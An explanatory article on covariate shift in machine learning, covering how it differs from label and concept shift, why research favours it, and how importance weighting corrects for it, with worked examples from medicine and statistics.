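# Covariate Shift in Machine Learning: The Assumption, Its Methods and Its Limits

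## What is covariate shift?

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a predictive model receives in use are distributed differently from those in its training data, while the relation between an input and the correct answer stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000, and lists uses in spam filtering, brain-computer interfaces, speaker identification and language processing. Some of the clearest cases are in medicine, where a hospital trains a model on one group of patients and then uses it on another.

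### Learning from examples

Supervised learning starts from pairs. Each pair has an input $x$ (a chest X-ray, say, or a row holding a patient's age, weight and blood pressure) and a label $y$ (whether that patient has the disease). The aim is a function $f$ whose output $f(x)$ comes close to $y$ for patients outside the data. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far off one prediction is. For numerical labels it is usually the squared difference; for yes-or-no labels it is often 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the whole population is the risk,

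$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

where $p$ is the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody can compute this number, since that would take data on every possible patient. Practitioners therefore average the loss over the $n$ training examples they have, which gives the empirical risk, and pick the function with the lowest value from some family of candidates. This procedure is empirical risk minimisation, and most of machine learning is a version of it.

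The case for minimising the empirical risk is that, if the training examples are independent draws from $p$, the empirical risk of any fixed function equals its true risk on average. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the short derivation. The function chosen by the minimisation looks better on its own training data than it is, so careful users measure its error on examples they held back. But the held-back examples normally come from the same collection as the rest. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) singles out the underlying assumption that the people the model is later used on come from the same population as the training examples. If they don't, the empirical risk is a poor estimate of the model's error on those people, and collecting more data from the same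 place does not fix this.

The assumption often fails. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoke. When tested on an older sample, models trained on younger people did worse than models trained on older people. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve, a score where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Scanners, imaging protocols and patients all differed between sites, so these figures combine the effects of several kinds of change.

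The labelled training data come from the source distribution, $p$, and people will use and judge the model on data from the target distribution, $q$. Empirical risk minimisation lowers the risk under $p$, but the user cares about the risk under $q$.

### Three kinds of shift

If $q$ can differ arbitrarily from $p$, learning is hopeless. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Looking at the new pictures, however many there are, would not reveal the swap. Some part of the old distribution has to stay the same, and the kinds of shift differ in which part does.

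Any joint distribution splits into two factors, in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common each input is, and $p(y\mid x)$ is how probable each label is once the input is known. In the second split, $p(y)$ is how common each label is, and $p(x\mid y)$ is what the inputs look like within one label, such as the X-rays of people who have pneumonia. Both equations hold for every distribution. The assumptions come in when one factor changes and another does not:

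- Covariate shift: $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$, so that $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$.
- Label shift: $q(y) \neq p(y)$ but $q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)$, so that $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$.
- Y|X shift, also called concept shift: $q(y\mid x) \neq p(y\mid x)$, whatever happens to the inputs.

Covariate shift can occur when a diagnostic model moves to a hospital with older patients. In this example, the only input is age group, and the disease affects 2% of people under 60 and 10% of people over 60 everywhere. At the first hospital, 80% of patients are under 60; at the second, only 30% are. A 70-year-old has the same 10% risk at both hospitals, so $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, but the overall rate of disease rises from 3.6% to 7.6%. Covariate shift can therefore change the proportions of the labels, although it is commonly misread as leaving them fixed.

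In the same example, whether the move is a covariate shift depends on which variables are inputs. Without age, the model can only predict the average rate for every patient, which is 3.6% at one hospital and 7.6% at the other. The move is now a Y|X shift, although only the model's inputs have changed. Dockès and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a model estimates the size of a tumour from a scan. Discarding noisy scans changes the mix of images but not the relation between image and tumour size. That relation does change if patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the dataset and the dose is not an input.

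An epidemic is the standard example of label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model whose training data contain 0.1% positive cases. In January it starts flagging 5% of patients. An outbreak makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms, so $p(x\mid y)$ is stable but the probability of disease given a symptom changes. If 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does, then at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 0.9% of people who cough have pneumonia. At a prevalence of 5%, 32% of them do, so a model that still used the old figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

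Y|X shift can occur when a clinic adopts a new definition of a disease. In 2025 an international commission proposed diagnosing obesity from waist measurements and body fat as well as body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). According to *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, at least 76 professional organisations have endorsed the change. *Beyond BMI* (Hwang and Laiteerapong, 2026) applied both definitions to the same US survey data for 2021–2023 and found that 42.9% of adults had obesity by BMI and 61.0% by the new criteria. About 39.5 million of the people who meet the new criteria have a BMI in the overweight range. The new definition changes their labels without any change in their height, weight or waist. A model trained on the old labels would now misclassify them, and correcting it would require new labels or the text of the new definition.

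The three categories can overlap. As the cough example shows, label shift usually changes $p(y\mid x)$ too, so read literally it is a kind of Y|X shift, but it keeps enough structure to be corrected. In the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes, "concept shift" refers only to cases where the mechanism that links features to label has changed, which is closer to how people use the term. Dive into Deep Learning notes that covariate shift and label shift can also hold together when the label is a fixed function of the input. For example, if every picture of a cat is unmistakably a cat, a collection with more cats of the same sort fits both definitions.

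The direction of cause and effect is a rough guide to which assumption suits a problem. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input helps cause the label. Amos Storkey gives the example of smoking and lung cancer in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (ed. Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk to a person with given smoking habits. Label shift fits better when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

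Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a real case is covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood from patients, but used university students as the healthy group because healthy older men were hard to recruit. The book calls this extreme covariate shift, which is doubtful by the strict definition. Nearly every older man in the startup's data was ill, whereas most in the population are healthy, so $p(y\mid x)$ also differs unless the blood values alone determine the diagnosis. Even if they do, the data lack healthy older men. The book also says that conventional methods were unlikely to fix the problem, which is right in either case.

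Label shift is also called "target shift" and, in Storkey's chapter, "prior probability shift". "Internal covariate shift" is a separate concept. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) used the phrase in *Batch Normalization* to describe how the inputs to each layer of a neural network change during training as the earlier layers update. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found that this change has little to do with why batch normalization works.

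### Density ratio and overlap

Under covariate shift, everything that separates source from target lies in the inputs, and one function captures it. The density ratio is

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the target density of an input divided by its source density. In the two-hospital example, patients over 60 make up 70% of the target and 20% of the source, so their ratio is 3.5; for patients under 60 it is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The value of $w$ at a particular training example is that example's weight, and importance weighting, the classic correction for covariate shift, multiplies each example's loss by it.

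The ratio only makes sense if every input possible under the target distribution is also possible under the source, so that $p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$. This condition is called overlap. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-disease dataset that contains only men. No weights can turn it into a sample of the general population, because it contains no women to weight up. A source that is broader than the target is harmless, although some of its examples will be of little use.

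*Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the first chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's textbook on covariate shift, assumes overlap by requiring the weight $w(x)$ to be finite everywhere. A finite weight can still be very large. If a type of patient makes up one in 10,000 people in the source population and half of the target population, overlap holds, but each such patient gets a weight of 5,000, and the whole estimate may depend on a few people.

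### Well-specified, misspecified and overparameterised models

The effect of a shift also depends on the family of functions the learner chooses from. A model is well-specified if that family contains the true relation between input and label, and misspecified otherwise.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let the true relation be $y = x^2$ and fit a straight line by least squares. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1; with inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. The relation never changed, but the best available approximation to it did. A family that includes $x^2$ has the same best member on both ranges. Sugiyama and Kawanabe's chapter takes the view that practical models are always misspecified to some extent, and that the case worth studying is a model that is approximately right. (A straight line through a wildly oscillating curve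 is no use under any distribution.)

An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, including any noise, which is called interpolation. A polynomial with $n$ coefficients can interpolate any $n$ points with distinct inputs, and large neural networks can often interpolate their training data too. Overparameterisation depends only on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, so an overparameterised model can still be misspecified. For example, a polynomial can pass through every training point on a curve that is not a polynomial and still be very inaccurate between those points.

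### What the learner has and lacks

The usual setting has labelled source data, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and unlabelled target inputs, $u_1,\dots,u_m$, such as scans of last week's patients whose diagnoses have not yet been confirmed. The target labels are missing, typically because they are slow or expensive to get.

Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explain why this is the case to study. A learner with plenty of labelled target data can train on them directly, while the problem has no general solution if only source data are available. Labelled source data and target inputs are enough in many cases if the covariate shift assumption holds, because the target inputs let the learner estimate $w(x)$ and the source labels supply $p(y\mid x)$.

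These data cannot confirm that $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same. A user can compare the two sets of inputs and see that they differ, but checking $p(y\mid x)$ requires target labels. The clinic in Lipton and colleagues' example faces this problem in January. Its model has not changed, so the rise from 0.1% to 5% of patients flagged must come from the inputs. If this is covariate shift, more patients now have scans that look like pneumonia, and the model's probabilities are as good as they were in August. If it is label shift, those probabilities are too low and the true rate may well be above 5%. The scans are consistent with both explanations, so the clinic would have to decide between them using other evidence, such as news of an outbreak.

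## Why is covariate shift studied more than other kinds of shift?

Most research on distribution shift assumes covariate shift, and the best count comes from natural language processing. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers with "generalise" or "generalisation" in the title or abstract, and found that the vast majority dealt with covariate shift. The count slightly overstates how common covariate shift is, because they generally assumed it if the task stayed the same, even though they noted that a change in the type of text often also changes the relation between text and label. The count is therefore better evidence of what researchers think they are studying than of what is in their data.

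Other evidence is less complete but also suggests that covariate shift gets the most attention. The opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009) describes six kinds of shift, but all five chapters in the book's part on algorithms are about covariate shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) names covariate shift and the arrival of new classes as the two main types, and leaves out label shift. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) found no earlier work on label shift in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues contrast the literature's "heavy focus" on covariate shift with the Y|X shifts that were most prevalent in their own tabular data. They want the field to change direction, but people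 who work on covariate shift also say it gets a lot of attention. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), for example, calls it "widely studied".

### Target risk without target labels

Probably the most important reason is mathematical. Under covariate shift the target density is $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and if overlap holds, $q(x)$ equals $w(x)\,p(x)$ wherever the target has any inputs. The target risk of a model $f$ is therefore

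$$\begin{aligned}
R_q(f) &= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,w(x)\,p(x,y)\,dy\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the covariate shift assumption and the second uses overlap. The result is an average over the source distribution, where the learner has labels, and $w(x)$ depends only on inputs, so no target labels are needed. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this equality the essential idea of importance weighting.

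At the first of the two hospitals described earlier, a model that predicts every patient is healthy is wrong about 3.6% of patients. Weighting younger patients by 0.375 and older ones by 3.5 gives an estimated error at the second hospital of $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 3.5 \times 10\% = 7.6\%$, which matches the true error there. Statisticians say that the target risk is identified, meaning that the distributions the learner can sample from determine its value.

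An unrestricted Y|X shift leaves the target risk undetermined, as in the earlier example of the swapped cat and dog labels. Suppose $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same in one possible world and every probability flips in another, so that a 10% risk of disease becomes 90%. (*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this flip as an example of two tasks that directly conflict.) The learner has the same labelled source data and the same target inputs in both worlds. But a classifier that is wrong about a fraction $e$ of patients in the first world is wrong about $1-e$ of them in the second, so its error is at least 50% in one of the two. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which studies methods for estimating how common each class is, reports no known method in that area designed for concept shift.

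Milder Y|X shifts are easier to handle. If no patient's risk can change by more than five percentage points, a fixed classifier's error rate can't change by more than five points either, so the learner has a range for the target error. But even a mild shift can be hard to measure. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of Y|X shift doesn't work when the source and target cover different inputs, because inputs found only in the target have no source value of $p(y\mid x)$ to compare with.

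Label shift is usually identifiable too, so identification doesn't explain why covariate shift gets more attention. In the pneumonia example, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of those without it. If 14% of this week's patients cough, the prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.14$, so it is 5%, and we can calculate this without diagnosing any new patients. The calculation would fail only if coughing were equally common in both groups.

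Identification also doesn't guarantee that a learner can succeed with finite data. In the closing chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, the learning theorist Shai Ben-David calls the bare covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous", because in realistic problems the same input rarely appears in both samples, so their labels cannot conflict. In his example, every label is 1 in the source sample and 0 in the target sample, yet a single fixed labelling rule could produce both if the two distributions cover different regions. Overlap rules out this case, but it still holds if the source distribution produces an input from the target's region only once in a million draws. A sample of 10,000 would then miss the region 99% of the time. With finite data the learner must also assume something about the labelling rule (Ben-David suggests that it is roughly linear), and some versions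 of the problem are provably hard even then.

### Selection, surveys and missing data

People often know how a covariate shift came about, because they caused it. Let $s=1$ mark the members of the target population who end up in the source data, so that $p(y\mid x) = q(y\mid x, s=1)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{P(s=1\mid x,y)\;q(y\mid x)}{P(s=1\mid x)}.$$

If selection depends only on the recorded inputs, the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves $p(y\mid x) = q(y\mid x)$. The same rule gives the density ratio, $w(x) = P(s=1)/P(s=1\mid x)$, so an example's weight is inversely proportional to its probability of being selected.

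Survey statisticians used this weight decades before machine learning researchers did. To get enough answers from both a small region and a large one, they might interview one household in 10 in the small region and one in 1,000 in the large one. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) showed that dividing each answer by the household's probability of selection and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate of the population total.

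Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) explain in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* that missing data have the same structure. Values are "missing at random", a term from Rubin (1976), if the chance that one is missing depends only on values that are present. Suppose a clinic chooses whom to test for cholesterol by age alone, and tests mostly older patients. The tested patients are the source, all patients are the target, and the relation between age and cholesterol is the same in both. Lang and colleagues add that estimating the effect of a treatment reduces to the same problem. Outcomes under treatment are available only for treated patients, and if doctors chose whom to treat using only recorded variables, generalizing from those patients to all patients is a covariate shift.

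Researchers are still developing methods from the connection between missing data and covariate shift. In *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026) prove that when values are missing at random and overlap holds, filling in a table amounts to solving one covariate shift problem for each incomplete column. Many existing imputation methods ignore the weights that correct for this shift. Adding them to a standard algorithm reduced the root-mean-square error by an average of 3% in simulations, a small but consistent improvement.

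Covariate shift came into machine learning through econometrics. James Heckman's 1979 paper, *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, dealt with data such as wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. Whether someone takes a job depends partly on the wage on offer and on circumstances that no survey records, so the relation between inputs and wages generally differs between workers and everyone else. To correct for this, Heckman had to model the selection process. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) restated the problem for classifiers but concentrated on selection that depends on the inputs alone, which left out this difficulty. Shimodaira, who coined the term "covariate shift", describes it in the 2009 book as a special form of selection bias whose simple structure "made it easy to be solved clearly", and says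 that selection bias without a specific structure is a difficult problem.

In some settings the assumption holds by design. In active learning an algorithm picks which inputs to send for labelling, and in a designed experiment a scientist sets the inputs. Either way, each input is chosen before its label is known, and a designer who samples with known probabilities knows the weights exactly. Drug discovery, one of Lang and colleagues' examples, is similar because chemists use the structure of compounds to choose which ones to screen, before anyone knows the results. Hiring, another of their examples, seems weaker to the extent that managers relied on interviews. If the managers' impressions predicted performance but aren't in the data, $p(y\mid x)$ will differ between past employees and new applicants.

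Label shift can also arise by design, since many medical studies recruit a fixed number of people with a disease and a fixed number without. When a model ages or moves to another hospital, nobody has sampled the target population, so sampling theory gives no reason to expect covariate shift.

### Causes and effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give a reason to expect covariate shift even when nobody controls the selection. They assume that the process that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how common each value of the cause is. A change in one is then no reason to expect a change in the other. When the input causes the label, $p(x)$ describes the cause and $p(y\mid x)$ describes the process, so $p(y\mid x)$ should stay the same when $p(x)$ changes. Their example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the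 RNA copied from a gene. Genomes differ statistically between species, but the basic splicing mechanism has plausibly stayed stable through evolution, so a model of splicing learned from one species might work for another.

When the label causes the input, the same argument supports assuming label shift. For example, a person decides to write a 7 and then draws it. The way people draw each digit, $p(x\mid y)$, stays stable, while $p(y\mid x)$ changes with the proportions of the digits, as it did with coughs and pneumonia.

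This is a problem for the causal argument as an explanation of why the field studies covariate shift more. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that he and his colleagues started from the intuition that causal mechanisms should be invariant, then noticed that classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects. If so, the argument supports assuming label shift for most classifiers. It also depends on assumptions that can be false, such as that there are no unobserved common causes. And having "no reason to believe" that $p(y\mid x)$ has changed is weaker than having a reason to believe that it hasn't.

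Many real models use both causes and effects of the label as inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that covariate shift then requires that the change of setting act only on the causes, and not directly on the effects. For example, a model might predict heart disease from smoking habits, which are a cause, and a blood test, which picks up an effect. Moving the model to a hospital with more smokers is a covariate shift, but moving it to one with a different test kit isn't, because the same reading then implies a different risk.

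The causal argument is stronger for images and text that people label from the input alone, because the label is the annotator's judgement and the input causes that judgement. An annotator who sees only a picture of a cat should give the same answer whether the rest of the collection has many cats or few. Even the handwritten digits fit the argument if the labels record what annotators read in each image, although the causal direction would be reversed for the same images if the labels recorded what the writers intended.

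Covariate shift may be studied more in large part because the field has worked so much on pictures and language, where the input usually determines the label. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites a series of studies on shift in vision, language modelling and question answering, and says that tabular data have received little attention despite their wide use in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The labels in tabular data are often outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, which the inputs alone don't determine, so covariate shift is a riskier assumption for these data.

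The label people give the same text can also change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a review that says "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Adding the product type to the input makes the relation between input and label the same across products, and they note that researchers commonly handle other shifts by turning them into covariate shifts in this way. But if the source data contain no mascara reviews, the source and target inputs don't overlap for mascara, and the model still has no examples of how to label the phrase in those reviews.

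### Convenience

Covariate shift is also convenient to work with, because the density ratio $w(x)$ captures the whole change and involves no labels. An arbitrary change in the joint distribution would require the ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, and Lu and colleagues consider labelled target data essential in that case. Label shift is arguably even simpler, since a problem with ten classes requires only ten ratios.

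Evaluation is also easier under covariate shift because the correct answer to each input doesn't change, so it is clear what a test score means. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same sentence has contradictory labels in training and test data, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. They also think covariate shift is the easiest shift for a model to handle without further training.

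Experimenters can create a covariate shift from any labelled dataset. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for tabular data, uses a typical method. It picks a random point $\mu$ in the input space and resamples the rows with weights proportional to $e^{-\tau\lVert x-\mu\rVert}$, so that rows near $\mu$ dominate. A larger $\tau$ makes the shift more severe. The selection doesn't depend on the labels, so $p(y\mid x)$ doesn't change, and the experimenter knows the true weights up to a constant. The same paper also creates a shift that changes $p(y\mid x)$ by giving each class its own random point, which is hardly more work. Simulating shifts in $p(y\mid x)$ is difficult mostly because it is hard to know what a realistic one looks like.

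### Do researchers study what they can solve?

Most of these reasons explain why covariate shift is tractable, but few suggest that it is common. Shimodaira writes in the 2009 book that he moved on to another subject partly because he "did not have a good application for covariate shift", although the theory had excited him. Wang and colleagues object that work on robust algorithms typically relies on structural assumptions that lack empirical validation. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) argues that existing methods assume either specific shifts or access to data from the place where the model will be used, and that neither assumption reflects how medical data change.

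Defenders of the covariate shift assumption usually reply that every method has to assume something. In his comments in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Storkey argues that knowledge of the training data is of no use without some understanding of which shifts are possible, and the example of the flipped probabilities shows that he is right. But the need for some assumption is little reason to choose covariate shift over label shift or a limit on how far $p(y\mid x)$ can move, and it doesn't justify the share of attention that covariate shift gets.

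Storkey also remarks that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would rely on such predictions without ever validating them in the target setting, so some target labels will eventually be needed. This weakens the case for assuming covariate shift, since the main advantage of that assumption is that it requires no target labels. With a few hundred of them, a user can begin to check whether $p(y\mid x)$ has changed, and Lu and colleagues note that weighting can then, in principle, handle a change in the whole joint distribution. Some labels arrive too late for this. If a model predicts lung cancer over the next five years, a hospital without old records would have to wait five years to check it, and until then rely on an assumption it cannot test.

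## How does importance weighting correct for the shift?

Under covariate shift, the target risk equals the source average of $w(x)$ times the loss, and importance weighting turns this identity into a training method. A learner has only a sample from the source, so it computes

$$\hat R_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Each term has expectation $R_q(f)$, so for any fixed function $f$, $\hat R_w(f)$ is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate function with the lowest $\hat R_w(f)$. With squared loss and a linear model, this is weighted least squares, which standard statistics packages include. Users normally have to estimate the weights, which adds error, but the method's main difficulties arise even when the weights are exact.

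### Two age groups

Suppose that 80% of source patients are young and 20% are old, that the target has the opposite split, and that age group is the only input. A model is wrong about 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. Its source risk is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%$, and its target risk is $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 17\%$.

The weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for young patients and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for old ones. Among 1,000 labelled source patients, the model makes on average 40 mistakes on the 800 young patients and 40 on the 200 old ones. Without weights, the error rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. With weights, the mistakes total $40 \times 0.25 + 40 \times 4 = 170$, which gives the correct error rate of 17%.

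But 160 of those 170 come from the 200 old patients, so the estimate is less precise than 1,000 patients would suggest. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives a simple measure of this loss by treating the weights as fixed and the losses as independent with a common variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average $\sum w_i \ell_i / \sum w_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted average of $m$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the two are equal when

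$$m = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2]}.$$

The effective sample size is approximately the number of source examples divided by their mean squared weight, because the weights average 1 under the source. Here the mean squared weight is $0.8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.25$, so the 1,000 source patients are equivalent to about 308 target patients.

The formula is only a rough guide because it rests on approximations, which Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) list in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. It depends only on the weights, although the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. In the age example, old patients' losses have larger weights and also vary more. An exact calculation gives $\hat R_w$ a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, against 1.2 for 1,000 target patients, which makes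 the sample worth about 230 patients rather than the formula's 308. The formula also never returns a value below 1, so it can't be used to detect infinite variance.

### When is the correction worth its cost?

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira worked out which weights are best for models with a fixed number of parameters. In the large-sample limit, the density ratio is best if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is well-specified. For moderate samples, the best choice lies somewhere between. One way to choose intermediate weights, called flattening, is to raise each density ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the unweighted fit and 1 gives full importance weighting.

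Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the trade-off. Let the true relation be $y = x^2$, let the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target inputs follow one with mean 1 and variance 1. Weighting by $w(x)^\lambda$ then makes the source data behave like a sample from a normal distribution with mean $\lambda$, so we can work out the line that each exponent leads to with unlimited data:

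| Exponent $\lambda$ | Fitted line | Mean squared error on the target | What 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $y = 1$ | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | $y = 0.75 + x$ | 3.06 | 779 |
| 1 | $y = 2x$ | 2 | 368 |

The unweighted line is flat because the curve falls on one side of 0 as much as it rises on the other. It is the best line for the source but fits the target poorly. The lowest target error any line can reach is 2, and raising the weights to the power 0.5 removes almost 80% of the error above that minimum. This reduces the effective sample size by 22%, whereas full weighting reduces it by 63%.

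If the true relation had been a straight line, weighting would only have done harm. The true function has the lowest expected loss at every input, so no reweighting of the inputs can make another function better. Feng and Tian prove this for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Weighted and unweighted fits therefore approach the same line and differ only in how much they fluctuate around it. For the two normal distributions in the table and labels with constant noise, the weighted line's expected excess error on the target is about 2.7 times that of the unweighted line in large samples, the same loss of precision as from discarding 63% of the data.

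A user rarely knows whether a model is well-specified, and most models are at least slightly wrong. Shimodaira's result favours weighting for misspecified models, but it applies in the limit of unlimited data. If the true relation is only slightly curved, weighting removes little bias, and it may take a very large sample before this outweighs the extra variance. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extend the case for weighting to some misspecified models that are more flexible.

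### How the variance gets out of hand

The variance of $\hat R_w(f)$ is the variance of $w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)$ divided by $n$. Rosenberg (2021) points out in *Covariate Shift* that this variance can become very large if some region is much rarer in the source than in the target. This can happen even when the two distributions look similar.

Weights can vary widely when there are many inputs, even if each input shifts only slightly. Suppose the source and target distributions are normal with variance 1 and means that differ by 0.5. With a single input, the mean squared weight is $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 779. With 20 independent inputs, each shifted by the same amount, an example's weight is the product of 20 ratios. The mean squared weight is then $e^{0.25 \times 20} = e^5$, or about 148, and the effective sample size falls to about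 7. Half of the target population lies in a region that contains only about 1.3% of the source population, and a typical source example has a weight of about 0.08.

The other cause is a target that is more spread out than the source. For a source with mean 0 and variance 1 and a normal target with mean 0 and variance $v$, the mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v(2-v)}} \quad \text{for } v < 2,$$

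and it is infinite from $v = 2$ onwards. The change is abrupt. The value is only 1.15 at $v = 1.5$ and 2.3 at $v = 1.9$, so a sample would still keep over 40% of its worth at a variance just short of the threshold. Overlap holds throughout, since a normal distribution gives every value some density. Even past the threshold the weighted average converges to the target risk, but its variance is infinite, so the usual standard errors mean nothing. The reverse case is harmless: if the source is the wider of the two distributions and they share a mean, the weights have an upper limit.

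Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, tested the method with finite and infinite mean squared weights. They trained a classifier on two-dimensional data whose source and target distributions were each a mixture of two normal distributions. The mean squared weight is finite if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. The weighted classifier learned fairly quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples and varied a lot between runs.

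More data helps little in such cases. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10. The most extreme of $n$ source examples then has a weight of order $n^{0.99}$. Averaging divides this weight by $n$, which still leaves a factor of order $n^{-0.01}$, so a few outliers decide which function the learner picks, however large the sample is.

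People who use importance weights in simulation can change the source distribution, which learners usually can't do. Owen wanted to estimate the probability that a software project averaging about 18 days would take more than 70. He simulated 10,000 projects with every task four times as long on average, then weighted the results back to the original durations. The effective sample size was about 5, and a single simulated project had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that could delay the whole project worked far better, giving an effective sample size of about 7,500 from 200,000 simulations. A hospital can make a similar choice while it is still planning which patients to label, but not once it has its training data.

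### What the bound of Cortes and colleagues guarantees

Cortes and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the target risk can exceed the weighted estimate. For a fixed function $f$ and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R_q(f) \le \hat R_w(f) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible weight, $d_2$ is the mean squared weight $\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2]$, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure the user accepts. The term with $M$ accounts for a single example with a very large weight, and it shrinks quickly, in proportion to $1/n$. The square-root term accounts for ordinary sampling error and usually dominates. The effective sample size is $n/d_2$, so the square-root term is the same as it would be with that many unweighted target examples.

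In the age example, $M = 4$ and $d_2 = 3.25$. With 1,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms of the bound are 0.8 and 14.0 percentage points, so if the weighted estimate is 17%, the target risk is below about 32% with 95% confidence. Unweighted data on 1,000 target patients would give a margin of about 8 points. Both margins are loose because the bound has to hold for every model and every pair of distributions with the same $M$ and $d_2$. The weighted estimate's standard error of 2.5 points implies a margin of about 4 points.

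The bound covers one function chosen in advance. If the learner picks from $K$ functions after seeing the data, $\log(K/\delta)$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$, which is a small change even for a large $K$.

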